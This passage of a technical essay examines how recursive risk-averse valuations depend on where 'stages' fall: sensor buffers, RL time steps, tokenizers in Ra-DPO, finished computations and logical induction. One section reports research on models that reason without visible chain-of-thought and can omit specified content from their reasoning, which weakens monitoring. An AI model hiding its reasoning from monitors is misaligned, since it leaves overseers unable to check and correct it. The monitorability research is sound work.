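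Bellini and colleagues give a reason to expect such valuations even in machines not designed to have them. They consider a learner that adjusts its estimate of a reward after each result and weights bad surprises 1 + b times as heavily as good ones. Its estimate converges to the value under Gul's rule. A learner that updated its estimate of each position from its estimate of the next would in effect nest the rule, with a stage at each update. Updates naturally follow observations, but a programmer can schedule them differently.

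The theorem therefore only partly supports the observation view. Once someone has fixed the dates and the information available at each, nothing else about the machine's history or wiring needs to affect the value. But the theorem takes the dates as given and is consistent with both 1/7 and 1/9.

### Comparing different flows of information

A machine that can give up some payoff to get a reading earlier has to compare payoffs under different filtrations. *Subjective Recursive Expected Utility*, by Klibanoff and Ozdenoren, examines what such comparisons require and extends Kreps and Porteus's model to agents that form their own probabilities. At each stage, the agent takes an ordinary expectation and then uses a function to combine it with the current payoff. The agent prefers risk to resolve early if this function is convex in the expectation, and late if it is concave.

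Six axioms give this form of recursive evaluation within any single filtration. They barely constrain comparisons between filtrations, which need only form a consistent and continuous ranking. An agent's preference for early or late resolution of a lottery can therefore flip depending on when it learns an unrelated fact. In the first of two examples, the lottery pays 0 or 9 with equal probability. If the agent learns the unrelated fact now, it squares its expectations, so early resolution of the lottery is worth 40.5 and late resolution 20.25. If it learns the fact at the end, it takes square roots instead, so early resolution is worth 1.5 and late resolution 2.12.

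In the other example, the agent gets 9 if a certain state holds and nothing otherwise. It assigns that state a probability of 50% if it will learn now whether the state holds, and 80% if it will learn later. With square-root utility and squared expectations, learning now is worth 4.5 and learning later is worth 5.76. The agent therefore chooses to wait, even though squaring makes it prefer early resolution of ordinary lotteries.

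An additional axiom rules out each case. Under invariance to irrelevant information, how the agent learns about the world makes no difference when the payoff doesn't depend on what it learns. Under consistent beliefs, the agent would bet on an event at the same odds in every filtration. The agent may still care about when relevant news arrives.

Both requirements make sense for a machine, even one that uses Gul's rule and so falls outside the theorem. Connecting an irrelevant thermometer shouldn't change what a robot will pay for insurance, and a program's estimate of the chance of a fault shouldn't depend on how often it plans to check. Neither requirement removes the difference between 1/7 and 1/9, because the two readings are relevant and the machine's beliefs about them are the same in both cases.

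### Buffers and simultaneous sensors

Sensors often store readings in a buffer and pass them on in batches. Suppose an agent receives a prize of 1000 only if eight fair binary readings are all 1. The expected value is 3.91. The table shows how the valuation changes with batch size.

| Readings in each batch | Number of stages | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.04 |
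| 8 | 1 | 1.96 |

If the alternative is a sure 1, the machine takes the bet when the batches hold four or eight readings and refuses it when they hold one or two. The sensor makes the same measurements at the same times in every row. A supporter of the observation view could reply that a reading in the buffer isn't yet an observation, since the program can't act on it. That is reasonable, but it means a technician who enlarges the buffer to save power also changes which bets the machine accepts.

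Another difficulty arises when two sensors measure at the same instant and a single processor reads them one after the other. Suppose the machine gets 1 if sensor A reads 0. If A reads 1, the machine gets 3 when sensor B also reads 1 and nothing when B reads 0. A processor that reads A first reaches a position worth 1 whatever A reads, so the whole bet is worth 1. A processor that reads B first reaches a position worth 5/3 if B reads 1 and 1/3 if B reads 0, and the whole bet is worth 7/9. The order in which a program happens to read its sensors can therefore lower the bet's value by more than a fifth.

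A designer could count readings with the same timestamp as one stage, which gives a total of one in this example. The clock's resolution would then determine which readings count as simultaneous. Two readings taken a millisecond apart would form one stage on a coarse clock and two on a fine one.

### How often the machine looks

Many controllers sample a quantity that changes continuously, such as temperature or position, so their designers choose how many observations to take. In control engineering, the usual model is a Markov decision process, in which a machine observes a state, acts, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, treat each time step of this process as a stage. One of their motivating examples is a planetary rover that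 should drive as little as possible while keeping the risk of mission failure below a limit. They use a nested risk measure because an earlier theorem shows that, under weak assumptions, consistent risk assessment over several steps requires one. The theorem doesn't determine how long each step should last.

The length of a stage matters a good deal. Suppose the final payoff is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and accumulates through steady fluctuations over an hour. A machine that looks only at the end subtracts 0.276 for risk. If it looks every half hour and keeps b at 1, it subtracts 0.390.

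The scaling that Lakshmanan and Pichler use for expectiles removes most of this difference. When a designer splits an interval by adding an observation, the risk levels of the two shorter intervals add up to the original level, as long as the agent's risk aversion doesn't vary over time. With this scaling, the half-hourly machine in the example subtracts 0.271, and very frequent observations lower this to 0.266.

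Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, often requires the same choice of time step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equal Risk Pricing and Hedging* (2021) uses nested valuation, applying an expectile, which is Gul's rule with linear utility, at each step of a financial hedging problem. *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* (2026) estimates the expectile of the outcome of a complete run. Splitting a run into shorter steps without changing the distribution of final results can change the first objective but not the second.

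Most reinforcement-learning research on step length concerns systems that maximize expected reward and so have no preference about stages. Even so, *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State* (2025) reports that the performance of many algorithms is highly sensitive to step length. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses one cause, which is that a single action matters less as steps shorten, so the estimated values of different actions become indistinguishable. To correct this, the paper rescales the differences between actions according to the decision frequency. *Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies another problem, a bias that arises when a policy that chooses its actions at random runs in discrete steps.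 The bias depends on the sampling frequency.

The number of stages can also distort predictions of how hard a task is to learn. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) points out that halving the time between interventions doubles the number of decision stages without making the task any longer. A bound on learning difficulty that grows with the number of stages can therefore become arbitrarily large for the same physical problem as the steps shrink.

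These effects make it hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a machine's preferences depend on stages. A machine that looks and replans more often can correct its mistakes sooner, but it also has more difficulty learning which of its many decisions produced the result. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) compares controllers that replan every 32 milliseconds with ones that replan every 128. The paper's own method largely kept its performance at the slower rate, while the others lost more. A fair test of stage-dependent preferences would have to hold the available actions fixed, as Bellemare and colleagues did with human investors.

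In medical data, measurements and treatments don't follow a regular clock. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) compares treatment policies that use steps of one, two, four and eight hours. It has to translate between step sizes before it can evaluate a policy on data with a different step. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) distinguishes clock steps from decisions, which can be any length of time apart. It recommends methods that preserve the natural intervals between decisions over the default practice of sorting data into equal bins. Binning would also affect the preferences of an agent that uses Gul's rule. Suppose a good outcome requires two favourable test results, each with an even chance. The prospect is worth 1/7 if both results fall into one four-hour bin and 1/9 if hourly bins separate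 them.

### When the machine forgets

Every filtration, including those Beiglböck and colleagues use, assumes the agent forgets nothing. Real machines overwrite memory, and a language model can lose the start of a long conversation when the text exceeds its context window, the amount of text it can consider at once.

Suppose the machine with two readings stores only the latest one and learns later whether it has won. If the first reading is 0, the machine can already tell that its ticket is worthless. But if the second reading is 1, it will replace the stored 0, and the machine will then value the ticket at 1/3. Recursive evaluation uses that later valuation, so after the first reading the machine treats the ticket as an even chance of something worth 1/3 and values it at 1/9. It gets the same answer if the first reading is 1. The first reading therefore doesn't affect the value the machine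 gives the ticket, even while that reading is still stored.

The machine could ignore its later valuations and use the information it has now. It would then price the ticket correctly after the first reading, but it might later reject its plan because it would assign different odds. Recursive evaluation guarantees dynamic consistency only if later valuations use at least as much information as earlier ones.

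An agent can safely forget some of its history. In Chow and Pavone's model, the assessment of risk depends only on the current state and on what may follow, so the machine can discard the path that led there, provided the state contains everything relevant to the future. For the two-reading bet, storing whether every reading so far has been 1 would be enough. If a language-model agent replaces its history with a summary, the summary must meet the same condition, which is much harder to check.

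### Tokens as stages

Tokens may seem the obvious stages for a language model, and at least one training method treats them this way. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the response that people preferred more likely relative to the other. DPO also discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the earlier model. The paper's method, Ra-DPO, adds a penalty for the risk of drift at each token.

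The recursion has two parts. Let *s* be the prompt and the tokens so far, *y* the next token, *s*′ the text after adding *y*, *R* the reward and Φ the one-step rule. Then

*Q*(*s*, *y*) = *R*(*s*, *y*) + Φ(*V*(*s*′)),

where *V*(*s*) is the average of *Q*(*s*, *y*) over the model's possible next tokens. At the end of the response, *V* is simply the final reward. Because *s* contains all the earlier tokens, nothing drops out of the record.

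Because *s* and *y* together determine *s*′, the formula, read literally, gives Φ nothing uncertain to act on. Zhang and colleagues then rewrite the recursion so that Φ applies to the position after one more token, which is uncertain because that token has yet to be drawn. They note that nested risk measures are not law invariant, so two ways of generating the same distribution of rewards can receive different values. This is compatible with adapted law invariance, which allows the value to depend on the order in which information arrives.

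For Φ they use either conditional value at risk, another name for average value at risk, or the entropic risk measure. Under the conditions that Beiglböck and colleagues set out, the entropic risk measure belongs to the only family whose value never depends on the stages. The training penalty is simpler than the recursion. At each position in a recorded response, it takes the ratio of the probabilities that the reference model and the trained model give to every possible next token, and applies Φ to the logarithm of that ratio. It then adds up the results over the response. The penalty therefore has one term for each token in the response but, unlike the recursion, doesn't work backwards from the end.

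Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. On IMDb film reviews with GPT-2 Large, Ra-DPO matched or exceeded TDPO, an earlier token-level method with no risk aversion, at identifying the preferred response, and it drifted less from the reference model. They then trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset of about 170,000 dialogues. Ra-DPO was almost always more accurate than TDPO and drifted less. On AlpacaEval, they compared these models' answers with a baseline model's and adjusted the results for length.

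| Method | Unit of evaluation | Averse to token-level risk? | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Whole response | No | 44.7% |
| KTO | Whole response | No | 50.2% |
| TDPO, version 1 | Token | No | 53.0% |
| TDPO, version 2 | Token | No | 52.2% |
| Ra-DPO, version 1 | Token | Yes | 53.9% |
| Ra-DPO, version 2 | Token | Yes | 55.7% |

The first version of Ra-DPO has only a slight advantage over the first version of TDPO, given reported uncertainties of about half a percentage point. The second version of Ra-DPO leads the second version of TDPO by 3.5 points, which is more convincing. The absolute percentages are hard to interpret because the paper names both GPT-4 and a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters as the baseline. All the trained models are very small by current standards.

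Zhang and colleagues contrast their approach with two methods that account for risk only over the whole response. KTO, which appears in the table, uses prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people perceive gains and losses. RA-RLHF, by Sapana Chaudhary and colleagues, applies a risk measure once per response during reinforcement learning. The experiments don't include RA-RLHF, which would have allowed the most direct comparison between one stage per response and one stage per token.

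Some token-level methods also do well without any nested valuation. *TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) scores each token of a rejected response by how much more likely the trained model makes it than the reference model does. It then adds the average score of the tokens with unusually high scores to the ordinary DPO loss. On a newer version of AlpacaEval, the method won 73.4% of comparisons, over 10% better than standard DPO. These results suggest that finer feedback helps training, but they aren't evidence that a language model should treat every token as a stage at which it revalues its prospects.

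### One token or two

A program called a tokenizer divides text into tokens before the model runs. Suppose a customer gets a payment of 1 if the model's reply is the word "refund", which has a 25% chance. One tokenizer has a single token for the word. Another splits it into "re" and "fund", and the model produces "re" with probability 1/2 and then "fund" with probability 1/2. If each token counts as a stage, the prospect is worth 1/7 under the first tokenizer and 1/9 under the second, even though the customer sees the same word with the same probability in both cases.

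If four equally likely steps produce the word, the value falls to 0.089. As the tokenizer divides the word into more equally likely steps, the value approaches a limit of 1/16, because the process resembles the earlier bet on a machine's survival. Tokenizers tend to divide text in less common languages into more pieces, so a recursive agent with a fixed b could value the same promise less in one language than in another.

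Scoring tokens without nesting doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the threshold for a risky token is 1.5, and a word that is a single token scores 2 under Ji and Wan's method. The word exceeds the threshold. If a different tokenizer splits it into two tokens that score 1 each, and the threshold stays the same, neither token exceeds it.

A designer could define stages by words or sentences so that they don't depend on the tokenizer. But sentence boundaries are also conventions, and a system that outputs computer code or controls a robot may not produce sentences at all.

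### What a sampled token settles

The observation view applies most clearly to text from outside the model. If a delivery company's system replies that a parcel has arrived, the model learns a fact about the world. The reply usually reaches the model as one block, so counting it as one stage seems more natural than counting each token as a stage.

By contrast, when a model samples the token "arrived", the draw settles what the model writes but doesn't change where the parcel is. Suppose the model wins a prize of 1 if it answers "yes" and the parcel has arrived. It samples "yes" with probability one half, and the parcel has arrived with probability one half, independently of the answer. If the sampled token counts as a stage, followed by the delivery company's message, the prospect is worth 1/9. If only messages from outside count, both uncertainties resolve in one stage and the prospect is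 worth 1/7. If the model can choose to answer "yes", its answer isn't a risk and the prospect is worth 1/3.

Dekel and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with players who randomise their moves in games. The difficulty is greater for Ra-DPO, because its penalty concerns tokens that the reference model might produce at each point in a recorded response. These hypothetical draws help measure drift, but they don't settle what the trained model will write or any fact about the world.

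The strongest reason to count a sampled token as an observation is that the model can learn from it about its own later behaviour. Once the model has written "yes", it will probably defend that choice in the rest of its answer. But the model may have settled on "yes" internally before writing any token that shows it, and then the token only shows the result of an earlier computation.

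## Stages as finished computations and settled logical facts

A machine can revise the value it assigns to a ticket without receiving any outside input. If the ticket pays when a certain program outputs 1, the machine might put the chance of payment at one half, then run the program and revise that chance to zero or one. A designer who wants to count this as new information could end a stage whenever the machine finishes a computation or settles a logical fact.

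### Why an ideal reasoner learns nothing by thinking

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes a computer with one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows the computer's algorithm can still be unsure of its output for two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss they didn't see, in which case only an observation will help. Or they may know the input but not have worked out the result, for instance whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. Thinking can reduce this second kind of uncertainty, called logical uncertainty, which is about what follows from things already known.

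Standard probability theory covers only the first case. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, because every statement implies every mathematical truth. A reasoner that follows the rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1950.

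The filtration, the record of which questions the agent can answer at each time, has the same difficulty. A mathematical claim holds in every possible state of the world or in none, so the filtration treats it as answerable from the start, and computing can't add it later. An ideal reasoner that used Gul's rule would value the ticket at either 1 or 0 before anyone ran the program, so a finished computation can't be a stage for that reasoner.

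### Room for mistaken beliefs about mathematics

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, model an agent that has to pay for its thinking. Instead of choosing an action, the agent chooses a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer program, and the program then outputs an action. Each program has a complexity on each input. This can stand for its running time, the memory it uses, its size or the difficulty of finding it. The agent chooses the program *M* with the highest expected utility,

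Σ Pr(*s*, *t*) *u*(*s*, *t*, *O*(*M*, *s*, *t*), *C*(*M*, *s*, *t*)),

where *t* is the input, *s* is the state of the world, *O* is the program's output, *C* is its complexity, and the sum runs over all pairs of states and inputs.

Unusually, *O* and *C* depend on the state, even though a program's output and running time on a given input are mathematical facts. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) explain why in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*. If an agent must decide whether a known number is prime, the best program just prints the right answer and stops, but the agent doesn't know which answer is right or how long other programs will take. The model therefore includes states that philosophers call impossible worlds, in which a composite number is prime or a non-halting program halts. An agent that thinks a program has a two-thirds chance of being right assigns two-thirds of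 its probability to the states in which the program is right.

Impossible states let a stage-sensitive agent treat a finished computation as a stage of resolved uncertainty, because the result rules out some of these states just as a sensor reading rules out ordinary ones. Recursive evaluation then works as before.

In Halpern and Pass's main example, an agent wins $1,000 if it correctly says whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 if it is wrong, and gets $1 if it passes. At even odds, a guess has an expected value of zero, so an expected-utility agent with linear utility passes, but it should guess once its confidence exceeds 50.05%. Under Gul's rule with b = 1, the agent would need a confidence of about 66.7%. All the valuations below use this rule and this value of b unless they refer to expected utility.

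In a formal version that makes the computation explicit, the number is below 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion), and the agent's program must finish within 2^20 steps (about a million). The payoff is −10 for missing the deadline, 10 for a correct answer, and 1 for passing. Halpern and Pass ask what it would be worth to learn of a program that always answers correctly in time. If the number is drawn uniformly, the program is worth little, because fewer than 4% of the candidates are prime and always answering "not prime" already earns close to 10. If primes and composites are equally likely, the agent can't expect to earn much more than 1 without help, so the program is worth close to 9. That value assumes a heavy penalty for wrong answers, as in the dollar version.

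### What it is worth to save some thinking

Ordinary decision theory measures the value of information by how much it improves the agent's choice of action. Halpern and Pass show that this measure ignores how information can shorten the agent's search. In their example, a safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1000 that is worth $1,000,000 to the agent, and the safe's combination has 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits of the combination doesn't change the probability of any secret number, so by the ordinary measure it is worth nothing. But it cuts the search from 2^40 combinations to 2^20. An agent that can try only 2^20 combinations is then sure to open the safe, whereas without those digits it has about one chance in a million, worth roughly 95 cents.

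They call this improvement the value of computational information. Let *q* be what the agent learns and E*q* the expectation after learning it. The value is

E[max*M* E*q*(*u*(*M*))] − max*M* E[*u*(*M*)],

with a technical adjustment for cases in which no program is best. The first term lets the agent choose the best program for each thing it might learn, and the second makes it choose one program in ignorance.

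This quantity can't be negative. Whatever the agent learns, the program that looked best beforehand is still available, and using it every time would give the same average as before. An expected-utility agent therefore never has a reason to refuse free and truthful information of this kind. The argument depends on taking an ordinary average over what the agent might learn, which a recursive agent with Gul's rule doesn't do.

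### A free test that the agent would pay to skip

A machine holds a ticket that pays 1 if a particular large number is prime, and it assigns that a probability of one half. It has two programs: an exact test, and a quick screen that never rejects a prime and rejects exactly three quarters of composites. Running either program uses negligible resources, and the machine has no decision to make about the ticket.

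If the machine runs only the exact test, the ticket is worth 1/3, like the earlier prize that depended on one fair bit.

If the machine runs the screen first, there is a 3/8 chance that the screen shows the number is composite, which makes the ticket worthless. Otherwise the chance that the number is prime rises to 1/2 divided by 5/8, or 80%, and the ticket is worth 0.8 / 1.2, or 2/3, before the exact test. At the start, the machine therefore has a 5/8 chance of a position worth 2/3. Under Gul's rule, that chance is worth 5/12 divided by 11/8, which is 10/33, or about 0.303.

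The machine would therefore pay up to 1/33 of the prize, about 3%, to skip the screen. The screen costs nothing, never flags anything wrongly and reveals only what the exact test will reveal anyway. Halpern and Pass's formula gives the screen a value of zero because it doesn't change any choice.

Not all preliminary tests have this effect. A test that settled three quarters of primes and three quarters of composites would leave the ticket's value at 1/3 whenever it gave no result. It would either reveal the prize or change nothing, which is the condition Andries and Haddad identified for harmless signals. The screen is harmful because a pass raises the ticket's value to 2/3, which gives the machine more to lose in the exact test.

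Other news arrives in many steps without any penalty. In another of Halpern and Pass's examples, an agent gets 100 for guessing a number between 1 and 100 and may first ask a truthful informant seven yes-or-no questions. Seven questions are enough to find any number in that range, so the conversation is worth 99 to an expected-utility agent. A recursive agent would value its position at 100 before and after every answer, since no answer can make it lose. Halpern and Pass also describe an informant that reveals the number only if the agent can factor the product of two large primes. That conversation is worth almost nothing to an agent for which factoring takes too much computation.

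The aversion to the screen can cost the machine something real. Suppose whoever pays the prize requires a certificate from the exact test, and each run of that test costs the machine *k*. The screen now saves money, because the machine needn't test a number that the screen has already exposed. An expected-utility agent uses the screen for any positive *k*. The recursive agent values the ticket at 1/3 − *k* without the screen and at 5/11 of (2/3 − *k*) with it. It therefore skips the screen whenever *k* is below 1/18, or about 0.056. With *k* at 0.05, it gives up an average saving of about 0.019. (The cost also makes the end of the screen a point at which the machine could choose to stop.)

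The machine's preference is hard to defend as a taste like that of a student who doesn't want to hear exam marks question by question. The student dislikes the experience of waiting for and hearing each mark, and it is hard to find anything comparable in a program that passes a number from one subroutine to the next, unless the designer put it there.

### Where one computation ends

The ticket is worth 0.303 rather than 1/3 only if the screen and the exact test count as two computations. A programmer could write them as separate functions or make the screen the opening lines of the exact test, and the processor would do the same arithmetic in the same order either way. If a stage ends whenever a function returns, the ticket is worth 0.303 in the first case and 1/3 in the second.

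A number below 2^40 can be tested exactly for primality by dividing it by every whole number from 2 to 2^20, since any composite below 2^40 has a divisor in that range. If every division counts as a stage, the test has up to about a million stages. Each division that leaves a remainder either gives the machine no information or makes it slightly more confident that the number is prime. The ticket therefore resembles the earlier bet on whether a machine survives, and the ticket's value can fall towards 1/4 but no further.

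The order of the tests also affects the ticket's value. If the exact test runs first, the screen adds no information and the ticket is worth 1/3. If two processors start the tests at the same time, the value depends on which test finishes first, so a hardware upgrade could change it.

A supporter of this view could restrict stages to results that reach the planner, the part of the program that makes decisions. That seems the best reply, because a half-finished calculation inside a subroutine can't affect what the machine does. But the boundary between the planner and its subroutines is an engineering choice, so this reply has the same weakness as the earlier one about buffered sensor readings.

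Metareasoning, the study of how a machine should decide what to think about, might help here. It treats each computation as an act whose expected value is the improvement it should bring to the eventual decision, minus the loss from the time and effort it takes. Halpern and Pass trace the idea to Good by way of the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, who studied how to trade off deliberation against action. Good observed in 1952 that, once the time and effort of thinking are counted, "less good methods may therefore sometimes be preferred".

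Metareasoning, however, needs a list of possible computations before it can value them, and how the list divides them can affect even an expected-utility agent if it looks only one step ahead. An example from Halpern and Pass can be adapted to show this. An agent earns 1 for correctly guessing a hidden bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. It can buy noisy samples, each of which matches the bit with the same probability. Halpern and Pass use the example to explain why people give too much weight to early evidence, since an agent that pays for each sample will at some point ignore the rest.

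Suppose each sample is right 80% of the time and carries a utility penalty of 0.04. The first sample raises the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 80%. A second sample alone adds nothing, because it either confirms the guess or returns the agent to even odds. The second and third together raise the chance to 89.6%, for a combined penalty of 0.08. An agent that values one sample at a time therefore stops after the first, while an agent that treats the next two samples as one computation takes both.

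For the expected-utility agent, this is a fault in the shortcut, and it disappears if the agent looks far enough ahead. The recursive agent would still dislike the prime screen however far ahead it looked, because it arrived at 0.303 by looking ahead.

Halpern and Pass avoid the question of boundaries by having the agent choose a whole program once, so the complete run is a single unit. They treat only one-shot decisions and leave sequences of decisions, and their consistency, to later work.

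### Prices on unproved sentences

Logical induction is relevant to stages defined by settled facts. A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language, such as "this program outputs 1", and revises its probabilities each day. Garrabrant and colleagues treat these probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 50%.

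A separate deductive process supplies theorems as one finite list of sentences per day, and each list contains the previous one. In the standard example, the list for day *n* holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) with a proof of at most *n* characters. The reasoner's task is to outpace this process by giving high prices to sentences the process will eventually prove and low prices to those it will refute.

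Good prices are ones that no trader can exploit. Each day a trader sees the price history and places orders. A simple trader might compare the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to compute its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some power of *n*. The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader with a finite tolerance for risk can make unlimited profits from it. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this condition and show that many desirable properties follow from it. For example, if the late digits of π are hard to predict, a logical inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a given late digit is a 7.

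The deductive process works in a fixed order and never withdraws a theorem, so its lists grow like the lists in a filtration. This makes it seem a promising source of stages, but its order affects values just as the order of sensor readings does. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if two programs both output 1. Neither program has run yet, and the machine gives each an independent even chance of outputting 1. The ticket is worth 1/9 if the process settles the programs on different days, and 1/7 if it settles them on the same day or begins by proving or refuting the single sentence "both programs output 1".

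The definition allows any computable sequence of growing lists, so it allows all of these orders. Even ordering theorems by the length of their proofs involves an arbitrary choice, because the length depends on the notation. Introducing an abbreviation could move a proof from day 200 to day 100 without changing what the axioms imply.

Logical induction is useful because it can revise probabilities before a proof is found, but this creates another problem. A good logical inductor may raise a sentence's price from 50 to 95 cents long before the proof appears, so the proof itself resolves little uncertainty. A designer could instead end a stage at each price change, but a recursive agent would then need probabilities for its own future prices. Tomorrow's price is the output of a program that the machine hasn't run yet, so the agent would be logically uncertain about its own stages.

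Logical inductors learn to trust their later beliefs more than their present ones. However, Garrabrant and colleagues say the properties they prove hold either in the limit or asymptotically, with poor bounds on how long convergence takes. They describe the algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical, and note that it doesn't choose what to reason about.

An asymptotic guarantee can't determine the stages for a machine that makes its decisions at finite times. Two markets could agree on everything except the price of one sentence during the first thousand days. In the first market, the price moves a little every day. In the second, it stays at 50 cents until day 1000, when it jumps to the first market's price. If one market is a logical inductor, so is the other, because exploiting a market means making profits without bound, and a trader can gain only a limited amount from finitely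 many altered prices. Yet a recursive agent whose stages followed the price could have a thousand stages in the first market and one in the second.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out a similar gap in an older standard, which required only that beliefs become consistent in the limit. A reasoner could meet that standard while being certain that a program outputs 0 and also certain that it outputs 1, until it could evaluate the program. Their own criterion is much stricter over a long sequence of such claims, but it still allows a reasoner to be badly wrong about any particular one for a while.

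### When a language model settles an answer

Language models make the boundary harder to locate because they can now do a lot of reasoning without writing it down. Without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. These figures come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). They measure the problems' difficulty for a student, not the time the model spent on them.

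The institute's interest is in oversight. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one model review another's actions and the text in which it plans them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), finds that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The planning text matters to the question of stages because it is also the most convenient record of when a model has worked something out.

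The trend seems likely to continue. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without written steps when their base model has a lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some architectural changes have the same effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs the same layers repeatedly. Each pass through the loop would be another candidate for a stage, and no pass would have to produce a token.

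Suppose two language models each hold the ticket on the prime number. The older model writes "it passes the screen" and later "it is prime". The newer model does both calculations internally and writes only the conclusion. If stages are defined by the written text, the ticket is worth 0.303 to the older model and 0.333 to the newer one, although they have done the same work. If stages are defined by finished computations, both models should value it at 0.303, but an outsider can see the intermediate result only in the older model.

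Written steps can also be misleading when a model does produce them. 凤凰网科技 describes AISI tests in which recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The report has no figures for how often models do this in normal use. Even so, if a step is missing from the text, that is weak evidence that the model didn't take it.

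None of these results shows when a model settles on an answer. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still use writing to reach its answer when allowed to. Researchers would have to look inside the model to find the moment it settles. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared models that reason in text with models that reason in latent states, internal numbers that don't correspond to words. They tested whether a monitor could tell when a model had relied on a hint, such as a leaked answer. The monitor's success depended more on the task and on how much access it had to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in text.

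Even with better access to a model's internal activity, the designer would still have to choose what counts as a stage. A tool that reads this activity might estimate the chance that the model will answer "prime" at 50%, then 80%, then 96%, then 99%, all before the first token. The answer is settled at the third reading if the threshold is 95%, and at the fourth if it is 98%. If every reading counts as a stage, the number of stages depends on how often the tool takes readings.

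## Choosing preferences for which stages make no difference

A larger buffer, a different tokenizer or a rewritten subroutine can each change how much a recursive agent will pay for the same ticket. A designer might conclude that the agent's preferences are at fault, and that the agent should accept reduction and care only about final probabilities. Every division into stages would then give the same value, so the designer wouldn't need to find the right one.

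Beiglböck and colleagues give a statistical argument for this position, although they defend a weaker requirement themselves. Suppose two machines sell tickets that pay 4000 a fifth of the time, one using a single draw and the other using two. A buyer who records only the payouts can never tell the machines apart, however many tickets they buy. An agent that values the tickets differently is therefore responding to something that cannot be detected from the payouts.

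### Why expected utility gives one value

Expected utility meets this requirement because of the law of iterated expectations. If *X* is the final prize and *u* the utility function, then

E[E[*u*(*X*) | first-stage news]] = E[*u*(*X*)].

The agent's expected utility at the start equals the average of the expected utilities it might have after the first stage. The same holds for any number of further stages.

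Recursive evaluation converts each expected utility into a certainty equivalent, but the next stage converts it back, so the conversion doesn't change the gamble's value. For example, if utility is the square root of money, an 80% chance of 4000 is worth 2560. A 25% chance of 2560 is then worth 160, the same as a single 20% chance of 4000.

The law requires coherent probabilities, meaning that the agent's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities it may hold tomorrow. An agent that forgets evidence, or is still unsure of some mathematics, can violate this requirement, and its valuations may then depend on the stages even under expected utility.

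### The Kupper–Schachermayer theorem

Segal's result implies that, given continuity, no other ranking of lotteries combines reduction with recursive evaluation. *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions* (Kupper and Schachermayer, 2009) proves two related theorems about numerical valuations. The first shows that, under mild technical conditions, a valuation that depends only on final probabilities and is consistent over time must be the certainty equivalent of some expected utility. The second permits a much smaller family of dynamic risk measures, which are used in finance to set capital reserves. The table states the second theorem's conditions in terms of a position's value, which is the risk measure with its sign reversed.

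| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Normalization | A position that pays nothing is worth nothing. |
| Monotonicity | A position that never pays less than another is worth at least as much. |
| Sure amounts | Adding an amount that the agent already knows raises the value by exactly that amount. |
| Law invariance | Positions with the same final probabilities have the same value at the start. |
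| Time consistency | Replacing a position with its value at a later date leaves its value today unchanged. |
| Relevance | A position that can lose but never gain has a negative value, however small or unlikely the loss. |

The theorem also assumes that new randomness can arrive at every date. The only valuations that meet all the conditions are the entropic ones,

*v*(*X*) = −(1/γ) ln E[exp(−γ*X*)],

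where γ is a fixed coefficient of risk aversion. This is the certainty equivalent of exponential utility. As γ approaches zero it becomes the plain average, and as γ grows without limit it becomes the worst case. Negative coefficients, which describe an agent that likes risk, also qualify. The best case doesn't, because an agent that looked only at the best outcome would ignore possible losses and violate relevance.

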